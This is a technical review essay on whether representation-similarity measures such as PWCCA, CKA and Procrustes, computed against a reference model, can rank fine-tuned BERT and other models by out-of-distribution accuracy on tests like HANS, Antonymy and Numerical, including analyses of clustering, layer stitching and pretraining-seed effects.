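The method would make more sense if we already knew from another source that one model was good. For example, a company might have a fine-tuned model that has handled unfamiliar inputs well for a year, and want to know which of twenty new models resembles it most. Ding and colleagues tested the most favourable version of this case, because their reference was the best model in the set they ranked. They did not test a reference that was merely good, or one from outside the set.

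The choice of OOD test set also matters. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MNLI or on SNLI, a similar dataset. They measured the accuracy of checkpoints from each training run on seven OOD test sets, subtracted the accuracy predicted from the checkpoint's ID accuracy, and correlated the remainders between test sets. The correlation was positive for some pairs of test sets and negative for others, and the sign for the same pair could change from one model to another. The largest OPT model, fine-tuned on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with rearranged words, where chance is 50%.

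This is a problem for any single reference, because one reference and one distance measure give only one ranking per layer, and that ranking can't be right for two tests that order the models differently. A model's good record on last year's inputs is useful only if next year's inputs are difficult in the same way.

There is some evidence that resembling a good model can cause better OOD accuracy. Yang and Park worked with small Transformers trained on statements about cities. They trained a weak model to bring its layer-5 activations closer to those of a good model, the teacher, and continued this during fine-tuning. Two weak models reached OOD accuracies of 0.28 and 0.27, whereas ordinary fine-tuning left both at or below 0.205, the level that Yang and Park treat as no real generalisation. Imitating the teacher's outputs did not help. When they tried 274 teachers on one weak model, its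 OOD accuracy correlated at 0.70 with the teacher's own, measured under a similar constraint on the representation.

But Yang and Park had to find their good models by fine-tuning 278 pretrained models and scoring them on the OOD task. Only 15 reached an accuracy of 0.30. The 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss included two of these, about as many as 27 chosen at random would. Yang and Park also didn't rank models by distance to a teacher, so their result supports the idea behind the reference but doesn't test the method.

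### The pretrained model

The pretrained model that each fine-tuned model started from could serve as the reference, and using it requires no OOD labels. But it hasn't been trained on the task, so we can't tell in advance whether a model further from it should be better or worse. Ding and colleagues did not try this.

### Clusters instead of a reference

A user could also look for groups of similar models and decide afterwards which group to trust. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) compares the ten of the hundred BERT models that did best on the lexical-overlap pairs with the ten that did worst. Using CKA on MNLI inputs only, it finds that the two groups form distinct clusters. This also suggests that the weak models here lie close to one another, rather than being scattered around the periphery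 as Ding and colleagues feared.

However, Brown and colleagues chose both groups by HANS score and left out the eighty models in between, where any boundary would be harder to see. They did not try to recover the groups from the distances alone.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, clustered all hundred models without HANS labels, but compared weights instead of representations. For each pair of models, they moved from one model's weights to the other's in ten equal steps and measured the loss on MNLI examples at each step. If the loss bulges upwards between the two models, they are in separate low-loss regions, or basins. Clustering the models by the size of this bulge gave one group of 88 and one of 12. The smaller group had much lower accuracy on the lexical-overlap pairs.

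Juneja and colleagues also clustered models for two other tasks. In QQP, the model judges whether two questions are duplicates, and the OOD test, PAWS-QQP, uses questions with rearranged words. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and the OOD test uses sentences from different linguistics papers than the training data. The table gives the average scores for each cluster, and higher is always better.

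| Task and OOD test | ID score, larger cluster | ID score, smaller cluster | OOD score, larger cluster | OOD score, smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, HANS lexical overlap (accuracy) | 0.844 | 0.839 | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| QQP, PAWS-QQP (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, CoLA OOD (Matthews correlation) | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The clusters are unlabeled, so a user needs a rule for choosing between them. Two simple rules are to take the larger cluster or the one with the higher ID score. Both rules pick the better cluster for lexical overlap and PAWS-QQP but fail on CoLA, where the smaller cluster is a single model out of 48 and that model has the best OOD score. They also fail on another part of HANS, the constituent pairs, where the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. The models that do well on these pairs tend to be in the smaller MNLI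 cluster. Which cluster is better therefore depends on the inputs the models will be given, so a user can't identify it from the ID data.

The CoLA result is also a reason to be wary of ranking models by their average distance to all the others, which would be a natural way to do without a reference if weak models do lie on the periphery. On CoLA, this ranking would probably put the best model last, at least with the distance that Juneja and colleagues used.

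Even choosing the right cluster gives only a coarse ranking. With groups of 88 and 12 models, only 1,056 of the 4,950 pairs have one model in each group, so cluster membership leaves the other 79% unordered. There may also be no clear clusters to choose from. Juneja and colleagues found none when they fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI.

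## Do the measures rank models that differ only in fine-tuning seed?

The measures rank the hundred BERT models moderately well. Ding and colleagues used MNLI inputs to compute each model's distance from the one with the highest lexical-overlap score on HANS, at each of BERT-base's 12 layers. Averaged over the layers, Spearman's rho between distance and accuracy gap is 0.568 for PWCCA, 0.551 for Procrustes and 0.462 for CKA, and Kendall's tau is 0.412, 0.398 and 0.329, respectively.

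These averages are unlikely to be due to chance, since only one of the 36 correlations they combine, CKA's at layer 12, has a p-value above 0.001. The exact size of the correlations is less certain. By a standard approximation, a rho of 0.57 from 100 models has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.70. Squaring 0.57 gives 0.32, so a model's distance explains about a third of the variation in accuracy ranks.

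The averages hide large differences between layers. The table gives Spearman's rho for each one.

| Layer | PWCCA | Procrustes | CKA | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.425 | 0.361 | 0.388 |
| 2 | 0.486 | 0.510 | 0.410 | 0.488 |
| 3 | 0.538 | 0.531 | 0.427 | 0.533 |
| 4 | 0.552 | 0.543 | 0.506 | 0.555 |
| 5 | 0.570 | 0.563 | 0.512 | 0.582 |
| 6 | 0.621 | 0.629 | 0.641 | 0.621 |
| 7 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.658 | 0.653 |
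| 8 | 0.653 | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.651 |
| 9 | 0.641 | 0.589 | 0.419 | 0.662 |
| 10 | 0.559 | 0.536 | 0.437 | 0.612 |
| 11 | 0.565 | 0.532 | 0.426 | 0.619 |
| 12 | 0.574 | 0.465 | 0.192 | 0.609 |
| Average | 0.568 | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.581 |

At layer 7, all the measures reach about 0.65 and order about 74% of model pairs correctly. Their results diverge in later layers. At layer 12, PWCCA still orders 71% of pairs correctly, while CKA orders 56% correctly, not much better than guessing.

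Finding out that layer 7 ranks the models best requires OOD labels. At the last hidden layer, a common default, PWCCA ranks them almost as well as it does at layer 7, but CKA loses nearly all of its ability to rank them.

### Which measure is best?

PWCCA's weighting doesn't seem to help on HANS, although Ding and colleagues mostly report PWCCA because they found that it did far better than plain mean CCA. Mean CCA averages 0.581, slightly above PWCCA, and mean squared CCA averages 0.580. Mean CCA's lead comes from layers 9 to 12, where it is ahead by 0.02 to 0.05.

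Ding and colleagues used the bootstrap to check whether the differences between PWCCA, Procrustes and CKA could be due to the particular hundred models. They compared the measures on their 2,000 random samples of the models. For each layer and each pair of measures, they found the range containing the middle 95% of the differences between the two measures' correlations.

They count the difference as statistically significant if the range excludes zero. This comparison is more precise than one would expect from the wide interval around a single correlation, because each sample uses the same models for all three measures, so an unusual sample tends to raise or lower their correlations together.

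In layers 8 to 12, PWCCA is significantly better than Procrustes, and Procrustes is significantly better than CKA. In layers 1 to 7, only some of the differences are significant, and the order varies. Procrustes is ahead of PWCCA at layers 1 and 2, and CKA is narrowly the best of the three at layers 6 and 7. The paper's overall ranking of PWCCA first, Procrustes second and CKA third therefore holds consistently only in layers 8 to 12. Even in those layers, a significant difference can be tiny, such as PWCCA's lead of 0.01 over Procrustes at layer 8.

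The bootstrap did not include mean CCA, so mean CCA's small lead over PWCCA might be due to chance. The bootstrap also resampled only the models, so it suggests that the order of the measures would hold for another hundred fine-tuning seeds of the same pretrained BERT, but it can't show whether the order would hold for another task or OOD test.

*GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on 50 of the hundred models, with 3,857 MNLI training examples as inputs. It tested a new distance, also called GULP, which compares the predictions that ridge regression makes from two representations when fitted to the same target. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and the strength of the penalty, λ, is adjustable. The distance is the largest difference between the two sets of predictions that any target of limited size can produce.

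The penalty makes weak components hard to use. A principal component with a share *s* of the variance enters the comparison with weight

s / (s + λ)

When λ is 0, every component has weight 1, and GULP orders models exactly as mean squared CCA does. When λ is much larger than every component's variance *s*, the weights are nearly proportional to the variances, as in CKA. Raising λ therefore moves the measure from CCA towards CKA. For example, when λ is 0.01, a component with 1% of the variance gets a weight of 0.5, and one with 50% gets 0.98.

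CCA, PWCCA, Procrustes and GULP with a small λ had the highest correlations with HANS accuracy. This agrees with the original result and also shows that, within a single family of distances, the ranking gets worse as more weight moves to the largest components. But both analyses used the same models and OOD test, so this one is more a check on the earlier analysis than independent evidence.

It is also not entirely clear which reference Boix-Adserà and colleagues used. They describe it as the best representation "with the lowest OOD accuracy", which is contradictory and probably a slip. If they did measure distances from the worst model, the result would be more interesting, because it would mean that the method also works when the reference is the worst model.

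### SVCCA

Neither test included SVCCA, and nobody appears to have published a rank correlation between SVCCA distances and the OOD accuracy of fine-tuned language models. The other results allow only a rough guess. Reducing the weight of the weakest directions a little did no harm in GULP, so SVCCA, which drops them, might do about as well as the other CCA measures. But if mean CCA's lead in the last layers is real, SVCCA may discard useful information in the weak directions.

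The nearest published test is on image classifiers. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 classifiers with various architectures and training methods on PACS, a dataset of pictures in four styles, such as photographs and sketches. The rank correlation with OOD accuracy was 0.23 for SVCCA similarity and 0.58 for CKA similarity. These similarities compare how a single model represents different styles, whereas the HANS test compares how two models represent the same inputs. CKA's higher correlation on PACS therefore doesn't contradict its poor results on HANS, and SVCCA's low correlation is weak evidence about how it would perform on BERT.

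### Two groups of models

A rank correlation of 0.57 could arise even if distances don't grow steadily as accuracy falls. The hundred models might form two groups, with the distances only separating one group from the other. Juneja and colleagues give some support for this possibility, since they clustered the models by their weights and got a group of 88 and a group of 12, and the 12 had much lower lexical-overlap scores.

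The clustering is based on how much MNLI loss rises along the straight line between two models' weights. Juneja and colleagues examined the five models with the best lexical-overlap scores, which they call generalising, and the five with the worst, which they call heuristic. The loss stayed low along the whole path between two models of the same kind, but rose in the middle of the path between a generalising model and a heuristic one.

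To turn this into a distance, they defined the barrier height of a path as the largest amount by which the loss along it exceeds a straight line between the losses at its two ends. Their distance, the convexity gap, is the largest barrier height on any stretch of the path. Stretches matter because the loss can dip well below the line and then have a bump that stays under it, which the barrier height of the whole path would not capture.

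They then scored each model by how much closer it is to one cluster's centre than to the other's. This score correlated with the model's lexical-overlap accuracy at −0.65 when they measured the loss on 256 MNLI examples, and more strongly when they used 512. The sign depends only on the direction of the scale. When they used the barrier height of the whole path instead of the convexity gap, the correlation was only −0.49.

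This scale uses neither HANS labels nor a reference model, although we still need some OOD data to know which end corresponds to higher OOD accuracy. These are ordinary correlations rather than rank correlations, so we can't compare them directly with PWCCA's 0.57, but the weights seem at least roughly as informative as the representations.

Euclidean distance between the weights also produced strong clusters that predict HANS accuracy. This distance is computed without matching up neurons, so it could work only if neurons keep their roles across fine-tuning runs. Juneja and colleagues looked for a reordering of neurons within BERT's attention heads that would align the models better, and found that the existing order was already the best match.

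The smaller cluster also does worse on MNLI. The difference is only half a point, but that is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger cluster, so MNLI accuracy carries some information about HANS accuracy in these hundred models. Ding and colleagues don't report how well MNLI accuracy alone would rank the models, so it is hard to say how much information the distances add.

### Combining the layers of two models

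Brown and colleagues compared the ten best and ten worst models on the lexical-overlap pairs to find the layers in which the two groups differ. In one of their methods, identity stitching, they ran an MNLI input through the first few layers of one model, passed the activations unchanged to the remaining layers of another, and checked whether the combined model still gave the right label.

Switching early caused almost no loss of accuracy for any pair. When the first model supplied more than about three quarters of the layers, which in BERT-base means a switch after layer 9, two models from the same group still combined with almost no loss, even though their classifiers had started from different random weights. A good and a bad model combined poorly, even on ordinary MNLI inputs, which both models usually label correctly on their own.

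They also computed CKA between the models on MNLI inputs, but their account of the results is inconsistent. In the main text, they write that in later layers CKA between the groups "significantly exceeds its value within" them. They define CKA so that higher means more similar, so this would mean that a good model resembles a bad one more than it resembles another good one. But in the appendix they write that the features of the two groups diverge in late layers, and that a distance computed from CKA puts the groups in separate clusters. The stitching results agree with the appendix, so the sentence in the main text almost certainly has the direction reversed, perhaps because they were thinking of distance rather than similarity.

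### A graded ranking or two groups?

We can calculate how high the rank correlation would be if the distances reflected only which of Juneja and colleagues' clusters each model belongs to. All 12 models in the smaller cluster score below about 16% on the lexical-overlap pairs, so the reference model, which scores 55%, belongs to the larger cluster. Without the reference, the clusters contain 87 and 12 models.

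Suppose the distances put every model in the smaller group behind every model in the larger one, and order the models within each group at random. In the best case, all 87 × 12 = 1,044 pairs between the groups are then in the right order. Within the groups, right and wrong orderings cancel out on average. With 4,851 pairs in total,

tau ≈ 1,044 / 4,851 ≈ 0.22

rho ≈ 3 × (87/99) × (12/99) ≈ 0.32

PWCCA's averages without the reference are 0.400 and 0.555. Even perfect detection of these two groups would therefore account for little more than half of the correlation. To reach a tau of 0.400, PWCCA must also order about 62% of the pairs within the groups correctly.

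Based on the clusters' averages and standard deviations, the difference between the two clusters accounts for about 29% of the variance in lexical-overlap accuracy. The rest is variation within the clusters, mostly in the larger one, whose scores have a standard deviation of 11 points. Juneja and colleagues also note that the link between the clusters and HANS accuracy is continuous, since models near the boundary of the generalising cluster behave a little more like heuristic models than the others in that cluster do.

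This calculation assumes that the representations divide the models in the same way as the weights. Two groups of equal size could produce a tau of about 0.5 and a rho of about 0.75, so the correlations alone don't rule out a different two-way split. Brown and colleagues left out the eighty models in the middle, so their results can't settle this. A plot of distance against accuracy for all hundred models probably would, but Ding and colleagues don't include one. On the present evidence, a very noisy graded ranking seems more likely than a division into two groups.

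### Why the best layers for ranking aren't the ones that differ most

The two sets of results seem to conflict about where in the network good and bad models differ. With both stitching and CKA, Brown and colleagues found little difference until the last quarter of the layers, and they conclude that the models build similar features early on and diverge only near the end. But the rank correlations peak in layers 6 to 9, and even layer 1 has a correlation of about 0.4.

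I think this is because a rank correlation depends on the order of the distances, not their size. The models may differ very little at layer 7, but in a way that correlates with their HANS accuracy. Stitching wouldn't reveal such small differences, because the remaining layers can still produce the right MNLI label. The differences are larger near the output, but more of them may be irrelevant to HANS, such as those caused by each classifier's random starting weights. If so, the models diverge most in the late layers but start to diverge much earlier than Brown and colleagues suggest.

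CKA at layer 12 is a harder case. It hardly ranks the hundred models at all, yet CKA in the late layers separates the ten best from the ten worst. Part of the answer is that separating extremes is much easier than ranking everything. If accuracy is roughly normally distributed, the ten best of a hundred models average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the ten worst average as far below it. A score that correlates with accuracy at only 0.2 would then differ between the two groups by about 3.5 × 0.2 = 0.7 standard deviations on average. Averaging over many pairs of models can make such a difference visible, even though the score is nearly useless for comparing two individual models. Brown and colleagues averaged over 190 pairs. (These come from only 20 models, so they are not independent, and confidence intervals that treat them as if they were would be too narrow.)

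The conflict is also limited to the last layer, layer 12. At layers 10 and 11, where the stitched models fail, CKA still has a rho of about 0.43. At layer 12, the large components that dominate CKA probably reflect the three MNLI labels, on which the models mostly agree.

Finally, the two CKA values may not measure quite the same thing. Brown and colleagues padded every input to 512 tokens, treated each token as a separate data point, and averaged CKA over many batches of 1,024 tokens, or two sentence pairs each. Their CKA therefore compares how two models arrange the tokens within a couple of inputs, rather than how they arrange thousands of inputs relative to one another. Most MNLI pairs are also far shorter than 512 tokens, so most of the data points are padding unless the code removes it. Repeating their comparison with one vector per input would show how much these choices matter.

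### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the HANS test on a language model newer than BERT. The closest attempt is part of the *ReSi* benchmark, for which Klabunde and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained SmolLM2-1.7B with different seeds. They followed roughly the same protocol but correlated the distances with differences in ordinary test accuracy, not OOD accuracy.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) shows roughly how much the seed changes the representations of larger models. CKA similarity was at least 0.890 between models fine-tuned on clean data with different seeds, whereas training on wrong labels lowered it to between 0.11 and 0.42. CKA could still rank models this similar usefully, since a ranking depends only on the order of the distances. But the comparison doesn't include OOD accuracy, so it can't show whether the remaining differences are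 related to OOD accuracy.

The RoBERTa models of Juneja and colleagues would be a good next test because they already have HANS scores and their weights form no clear clusters. If representation distances ranked these models as well as they rank the BERT models, a division into two groups would be very unlikely to explain the result.

The protocol has had less success with image classifiers. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) trained 50 copies of ResNet-18, a standard image network, with different seeds and tested them on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. With the most accurate network as the reference, the average rho was 0.139 for CKA and 0.145 for a modified CKA that corrects for how similar the input images are to one another. Even for accuracy on uncorrupted images, CKA's rho was only 0.163.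 Unlike the hundred BERTs, these networks did not start from a shared pretrained model, so the seed determined all of their starting weights.

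## Why does the prediction fail when the pretraining seed also varies?

The correlations are much weaker when the pretraining seed also varies, but the pretraining seed may not be the cause. Ding and colleagues took ten BERT-medium models (8 hidden layers of 512 neurons) that differed only in their pretraining seed, and fine-tuned each on MNLI with ten seeds. They applied the same protocol as for HANS to these hundred models, but with two other OOD tests, Antonymy and Numerical. The table gives the averages over the eight layers.

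| Measure | Antonymy: rho | Antonymy: tau | Antonymy: pairs in the right order | Numerical: rho | Numerical: tau | Numerical: pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.243 | 0.178 | 59% | 0.071 | 0.049 | 52% |
| CKA | 0.227 | 0.160 | 58% | 0.122 | 0.084 | 54% |
| PWCCA | 0.204 | 0.152 | 58% | 0.031 | 0.023 | 51% |

PWCCA orders 71% of pairs correctly on HANS, but its tau on the Numerical test is 0.023. Leaving out the reference model lowers that tau to about 0.003, which is no better than guessing.

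Boix-Adserà and colleagues repeated the test on the same hundred models and also found no large correlation. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) still includes Ding and colleagues' challenge set among its benchmarks for new measures.

### What the two tests contain

Both tests come from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018). For Antonymy, a program took sentences from MNLI's held-out pairs and swapped one word in each for its antonym. The original sentence is the premise and the altered one is the hypothesis, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". The correct label is always contradiction. Antonymy has 1,561 pairs from MNLI's matched genres (the kinds of text also in the training data) and 1,734 from other genres.

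The Numerical test has 7,596 pairs, whose premises come from algebra word problems. One premise is "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags". Its hypothesis changes 350 to "less than 750", so the premise entails the hypothesis. Changing the number without adding a phrase like "less than" gives a contradiction. Swapping the premise and hypothesis of an entailment pair gives a neutral pair.

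The automatic labels are imperfect. Naik and colleagues had three people check 100 pairs from each test, and at least two agreed with the label on 86% of the Antonymy pairs and 91% of the Numerical pairs.

In both tests, the hypothesis repeats nearly every word of the premise, so a model that relies on word overlap does badly, as it does on HANS. But a model can also do well on Antonymy by answering "contradiction" too often, whether or not it knows antonyms.

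### A weak signal on Antonymy

Ding and colleagues describe the challenge set as one where no measure does statistically better than chance, but their layer-by-layer results for Antonymy don't quite fit this. Of the 24 values of rho (three measures at eight layers), 18 have a p-value below 0.05, and the highest rho is 0.346, for PWCCA at layer 6. On the Numerical test, only 4 of the 24 p-values are below 0.05, and the highest rho is 0.260, for CKA at layer 6.

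However, these p-values are calculated as if the hundred models were independent, and models with the same pretraining seed resemble one another. In a one-sided test, a rho of about 0.17 is significant with a hundred independent models, but with ten it must be about 0.56. The challenge set's effective number of independent models is somewhere between ten and a hundred, so a rho of 0.25 could easily be due to chance. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the p-values are invalid and that correct ones would tend to be larger.

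A sounder test would resample whole pretraining seeds instead of single models. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) propose a bootstrap that resamples both pretraining seeds and test examples. Their proof covers averages such as accuracy, so using the bootstrap for rank correlations would need some care. Ten pretraining seeds also aren't many to resample from.

The p-values for mean CCA appear to be inverted. At layer 5 on Antonymy, mean CCA has a rho of 0.339 and a p-value of 1.0, whereas a one-sided test should give about 0.0003. At layer 2, where rho is only 0.047, the p-value is lower, at 0.68. In another of the paper's tests, mean CCA has a rho of 0.849, close to those of the other measures, and again a p-value of 1.0. Most likely the correlations are right and the code tested for a correlation in the opposite direction. Averaged over layers, mean CCA's rho is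 0.21 on Antonymy and 0.00 on the Numerical test, so it does no better than the three main measures.

### Do the models differ too little in accuracy?

Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may vary less on these tests than on HANS. A narrow spread lowers a rank correlation if the distances also contain differences unrelated to accuracy, because these disturb the order more easily when accuracies are close together. The narrow spread doesn't lower the correlation by itself, since rank correlation depends only on order.

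We can estimate how narrow the spread would have to be. Suppose that one part of the distance is proportional to the accuracy gap, and that an unrelated part stays the same size from test to test. If the correlation on HANS is *r*, and the standard deviation of accuracy shrinks to a fraction *u* of its size on HANS, the new correlation is

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

For Procrustes, *r* is 0.551 on HANS, where the lexical-overlap scores have a standard deviation of about 12 points. That standard deviation would have to shrink to about 4.5 points to lower the correlation to 0.243, the value on Antonymy, and to about 1.3 points to lower it to 0.071, the value on the Numerical test.

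Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, measured how much BERT-base's accuracy on both tests varied across ten fine-tuning seeds. The standard deviation was 0.9 points on Antonymy and 3.8 points on the Numerical test. A narrow spread could therefore explain the weak correlation on Antonymy, but not on the Numerical test, where accuracy varies about three times too much. If a narrow spread were the cause, the measures should also do better on the Numerical test than on Antonymy, but they do worse.

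This is only indirect evidence. Zhou and colleagues used a larger BERT with a single pretraining seed, and a one-point change in accuracy may not correspond to the same change in the representation on every test. A more direct check would be to pick a subset of the HANS models with similar accuracies and see whether the correlation falls as much as the formula predicts.

### Are two sources of variation harder to handle than one?

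The second suggestion from Ding and colleagues is that a measure may struggle to account for pretraining and fine-tuning variation at the same time. Both seeds certainly affect OOD accuracy. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), pretrained BERT-large with five seeds and fine-tuned each model on MNLI twenty times. For each test, they report an F statistic, which compares the variation between pretraining seeds with the variation within them. With twenty models per pretraining seed, one can estimate the pretraining seed's share of the variance from

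F ≈ 1 + 20 × (variance between pretraining seeds / variance within them)

| Test | F | Estimated share of variance due to the pretraining seed | Spearman's rho with MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 1.7 | 3% | – |
| HANS | 5.0 | 16% | 0.07 |
| Numerical | 12.0 | 36% | 0.18 |
| Antonymy, matched | 15.5 | 42% | 0.05 |

The shares are rough because they come from only five pretraining seeds, but the pretraining seed clearly matters on both tests that Ding and colleagues chose. Sellam and colleagues got a similar result with 25 pretraining seeds for BERT-base. On HANS pairs labelled non-entailment, two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model gave the same answer 88.3% of the time, compared with 81.9% for two models fine-tuned from different pretrained models. On MNLI, the numbers were 93.6% and 90.1%.

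It is less clear that varying the pretraining seed causes the weaker correlations. A plausible mechanism is that pretraining seeds change the representations in many ways that don't affect accuracy. Ding and colleagues found that, according to PWCCA, layer 7 of one pretrained BERT-base is further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. Fine-tuning probably doesn't remove such large differences. Ninety of the hundred models in the challenge set have a different pretraining seed from the reference, so their distances from it may mostly reflect differences from pretraining.

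The nine models that share the reference's pretraining seed could account for most of the correlation on Antonymy. If these nine were the closest to the reference and all more accurate than the other ninety, and the distances were otherwise random, then 9 × 90 = 810 of the 4,851 pairs without the reference would be in the right order, and the rest would cancel out on average. This would give a tau of 0.17 and a rho of about 0.25, compared with measured values without the reference of 0.13 to 0.16 for tau and 0.18 to 0.22 for rho. The calculation gives an upper limit on the nine models' contribution, since they are unlikely to all be more accurate than the others. Still, the distances may show little more than which models come from the same pretraining run.

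The image models in the challenge set suggest a slightly different explanation, which is that the prediction may fail when models have no common trained starting point. Ding and colleagues trained a hundred copies of ResNet-14, a small image network, from scratch and tested them on CIFAR-10C, a set of images with 19 kinds of corruption. The average rho was 0.060 for Procrustes and 0.057 for CKA. (These values are from the paper's appendix, because the columns in the main table seem to be mixed up.) Each network had only one training stage and one seed, so two sources of variation can't explain this result. Most or all of the BERT-medium models and the ResNet-18 networks of Cui and colleagues also had no common trained starting point.

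Comparing the challenge set with the HANS experiment can't settle the matter, because the model size and the OOD test changed along with the pretraining seeds. Three further analyses could separate these causes:

- Rank the BERT-medium models by HANS accuracy. If the correlation is still about 0.5, the Antonymy and Numerical tests are the problem.
- Rank the original hundred BERT-base models, which share one pretrained model, by Antonymy and Numerical accuracy. If the correlation is still low, the pretraining seed isn't needed to explain the failure.
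- Compute the correlation separately for each pretraining seed in the challenge set. Each group has only ten models, but averaging over the ten groups would make the result more reliable.

Ding and colleagues report none of these, and nobody else appears to have published them. They would take little compute to run, since the models already exist.

### Is there too much noise?

Ding and colleagues also suggest that the Numerical test may have a lower signal-to-noise ratio. The noise could be in the accuracy scores or in the distances.

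Accuracy can vary between seeds because a model's answers to individual examples change independently or because many answers change together. Independent changes are noise that reveals little about a model's general ability, and Zhou and colleagues measured this noise. For BERT-base, it would produce a standard deviation of 0.56 points on Antonymy and 0.33 points on the Numerical test. This noise accounts for about 40% of the variance on Antonymy but less than 1% on the Numerical test, where the correlations are weakest, so it can't explain the failure there.

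On the Numerical test, the answers mostly change together, probably because all the pairs come from a few rules. Zhou and colleagues also found that accuracy on this test can change dramatically between checkpoints only 500 training steps apart in the same run, while MNLI accuracy stays almost constant. The representations of two such checkpoints are probably very similar. If a small change in the model can flip many answers at once, the final accuracy depends partly on when training stops, and a distance computed over thousands of ordinary MNLI inputs would hardly reflect that change. This seems the most likely explanation for the Numerical test, but nobody seems to have measured the distances between such checkpoints.

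Some evidence also suggests that the distances are noisy. In the experiment of Boix-Adserà and colleagues, the only distance with significant correlations was GULP with λ above 0.01, which gives little weight to the weaker principal components. On HANS, GULP did best with a small λ. CKA, which is also dominated by the largest components, ranks last of the three main measures on HANS but first on the Numerical test. These results would be expected if different pretraining seeds produce irrelevant differences in the weaker components. But the correlations are small, and the significance tests have the same problem with shared seeds, so the evidence is only suggestive.

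### Pretraining as a lottery

In November 2026, Yang and Park published the most detailed study of how pretraining seeds affect OOD accuracy. They trained small Transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified each city only by a number and never gave its coordinates, so the models had to infer the map. Yang and Park pretrained 278 models that differed only in their initial weights and data order.

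They then fine-tuned every model to give the angle between two lines, each connecting two cities. In the training examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The OOD examples combined cities from both groups. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct, and chance accuracy was 0.06.

The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but OOD accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. To rule out the remaining differences in loss as the cause, Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point in pretraining where each had reached the same loss. OOD accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, and it correlated at 0.84 with the OOD accuracy of the same models fine-tuned from the end of pretraining.

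The pretraining seed affected OOD accuracy more than the fine-tuning seed did. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, the pretraining seed explained 74% of the variance in OOD accuracy. It explained 90% in a smaller experiment with seven models they picked to cover the whole range. They also combined the initial weights of ten models with the data orders of the same ten, and found that neither the weights nor the data order alone determined how well a combination did.

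Yang and Park tried to predict OOD accuracy from the pretrained representations. Summaries of the representations' geometry, such as how many dimensions they effectively use, correlated with OOD accuracy at 0.16 or less in absolute value. They also fitted a linear regression probe that predicted the angle from the hidden state just before the answer, using only questions about cities in the same group. The probe's score correlated with later OOD accuracy at 0.32. Of the 15 models that reached an accuracy of 0.30, 7 were among the top tenth by probe score, compared with one or two expected by chance. The probe therefore predicts OOD accuracy better than chance, but only weakly, since the top tenth excludes more than half of the good models.

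They found a better predictor by holding each model's representation nearly fixed during fine-tuning. Normally, even the poor models learned the training task, with a median accuracy of 0.89 on new questions of the same kind, because fine-tuning could reshape their representations. Under this restriction, poor models often failed to learn the task at all. ID accuracy then distinguished the models that generalised from those that did not with an AUC of 0.95, meaning that a model that generalised had a 95% chance of scoring higher than one that did not.

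Other experiments show that the representations cause the differences in OOD accuracy. When Yang and Park added the true coordinates of each city to a model's activations throughout training, average OOD accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90, but it stayed at 0.17 when they added shuffled coordinates. Copying a good model's activations into weak models also helped, as described earlier.

Copying raised OOD accuracy from 0.08 to 0.32 even for a model whose pretraining data never related the Americas to the rest of the world. The fine-tuning examples still never mixed the groups. The true coordinates allow an accuracy of 0.90, so copying transfers only part of what a good representation can provide.

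The copying result also holds in real but small language models. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M each come in ten versions differing only in pretraining seed. Yang and Park fine-tuned them on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked which country a person lives in, for people whose city and country the models had never had to combine. For the 160M version with the lowest accuracy, copying a good version's layer 10 raised accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40, while a control that held the model close to its own original representation reached only 0.26. In Pythia-410M, copying from layers 20 and 22 beat the same control in 22 of 24 settings. Copying from layer 16 of Pythia-410M or layer 2 of Pythia-160M added little.

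### How representations can matter even if distances don't predict

These results can be compatible with the failure on the challenge set, even though Yang and Park copy a representation by reducing a distance, the squared difference between the two models' layer-5 activations. If this distance gets close enough to zero, all the individual differences become small, including the ones that matter for generalisation. No ordinary model is that close to the reference, and a single distance doesn't show which individual differences contribute to it.

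A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that *k* independent properties contribute equally to the variation in distance from the reference, and that one of them completely determines the accuracy gap on some test. The correlation between the distance and the gap is then

1 / √k

With 3 such properties, the correlation is 0.58, about as high as on HANS. With 17, it is 0.24, the same as for Procrustes on Antonymy, and with 200 it is 0.07, the same as on the Numerical test. Real properties aren't independent or equally important, so 3, 17 and 200 aren't estimates of how many properties BERT's representations have. The example only shows that a distance can predict accuracy poorly even if the representation completely determines accuracy.

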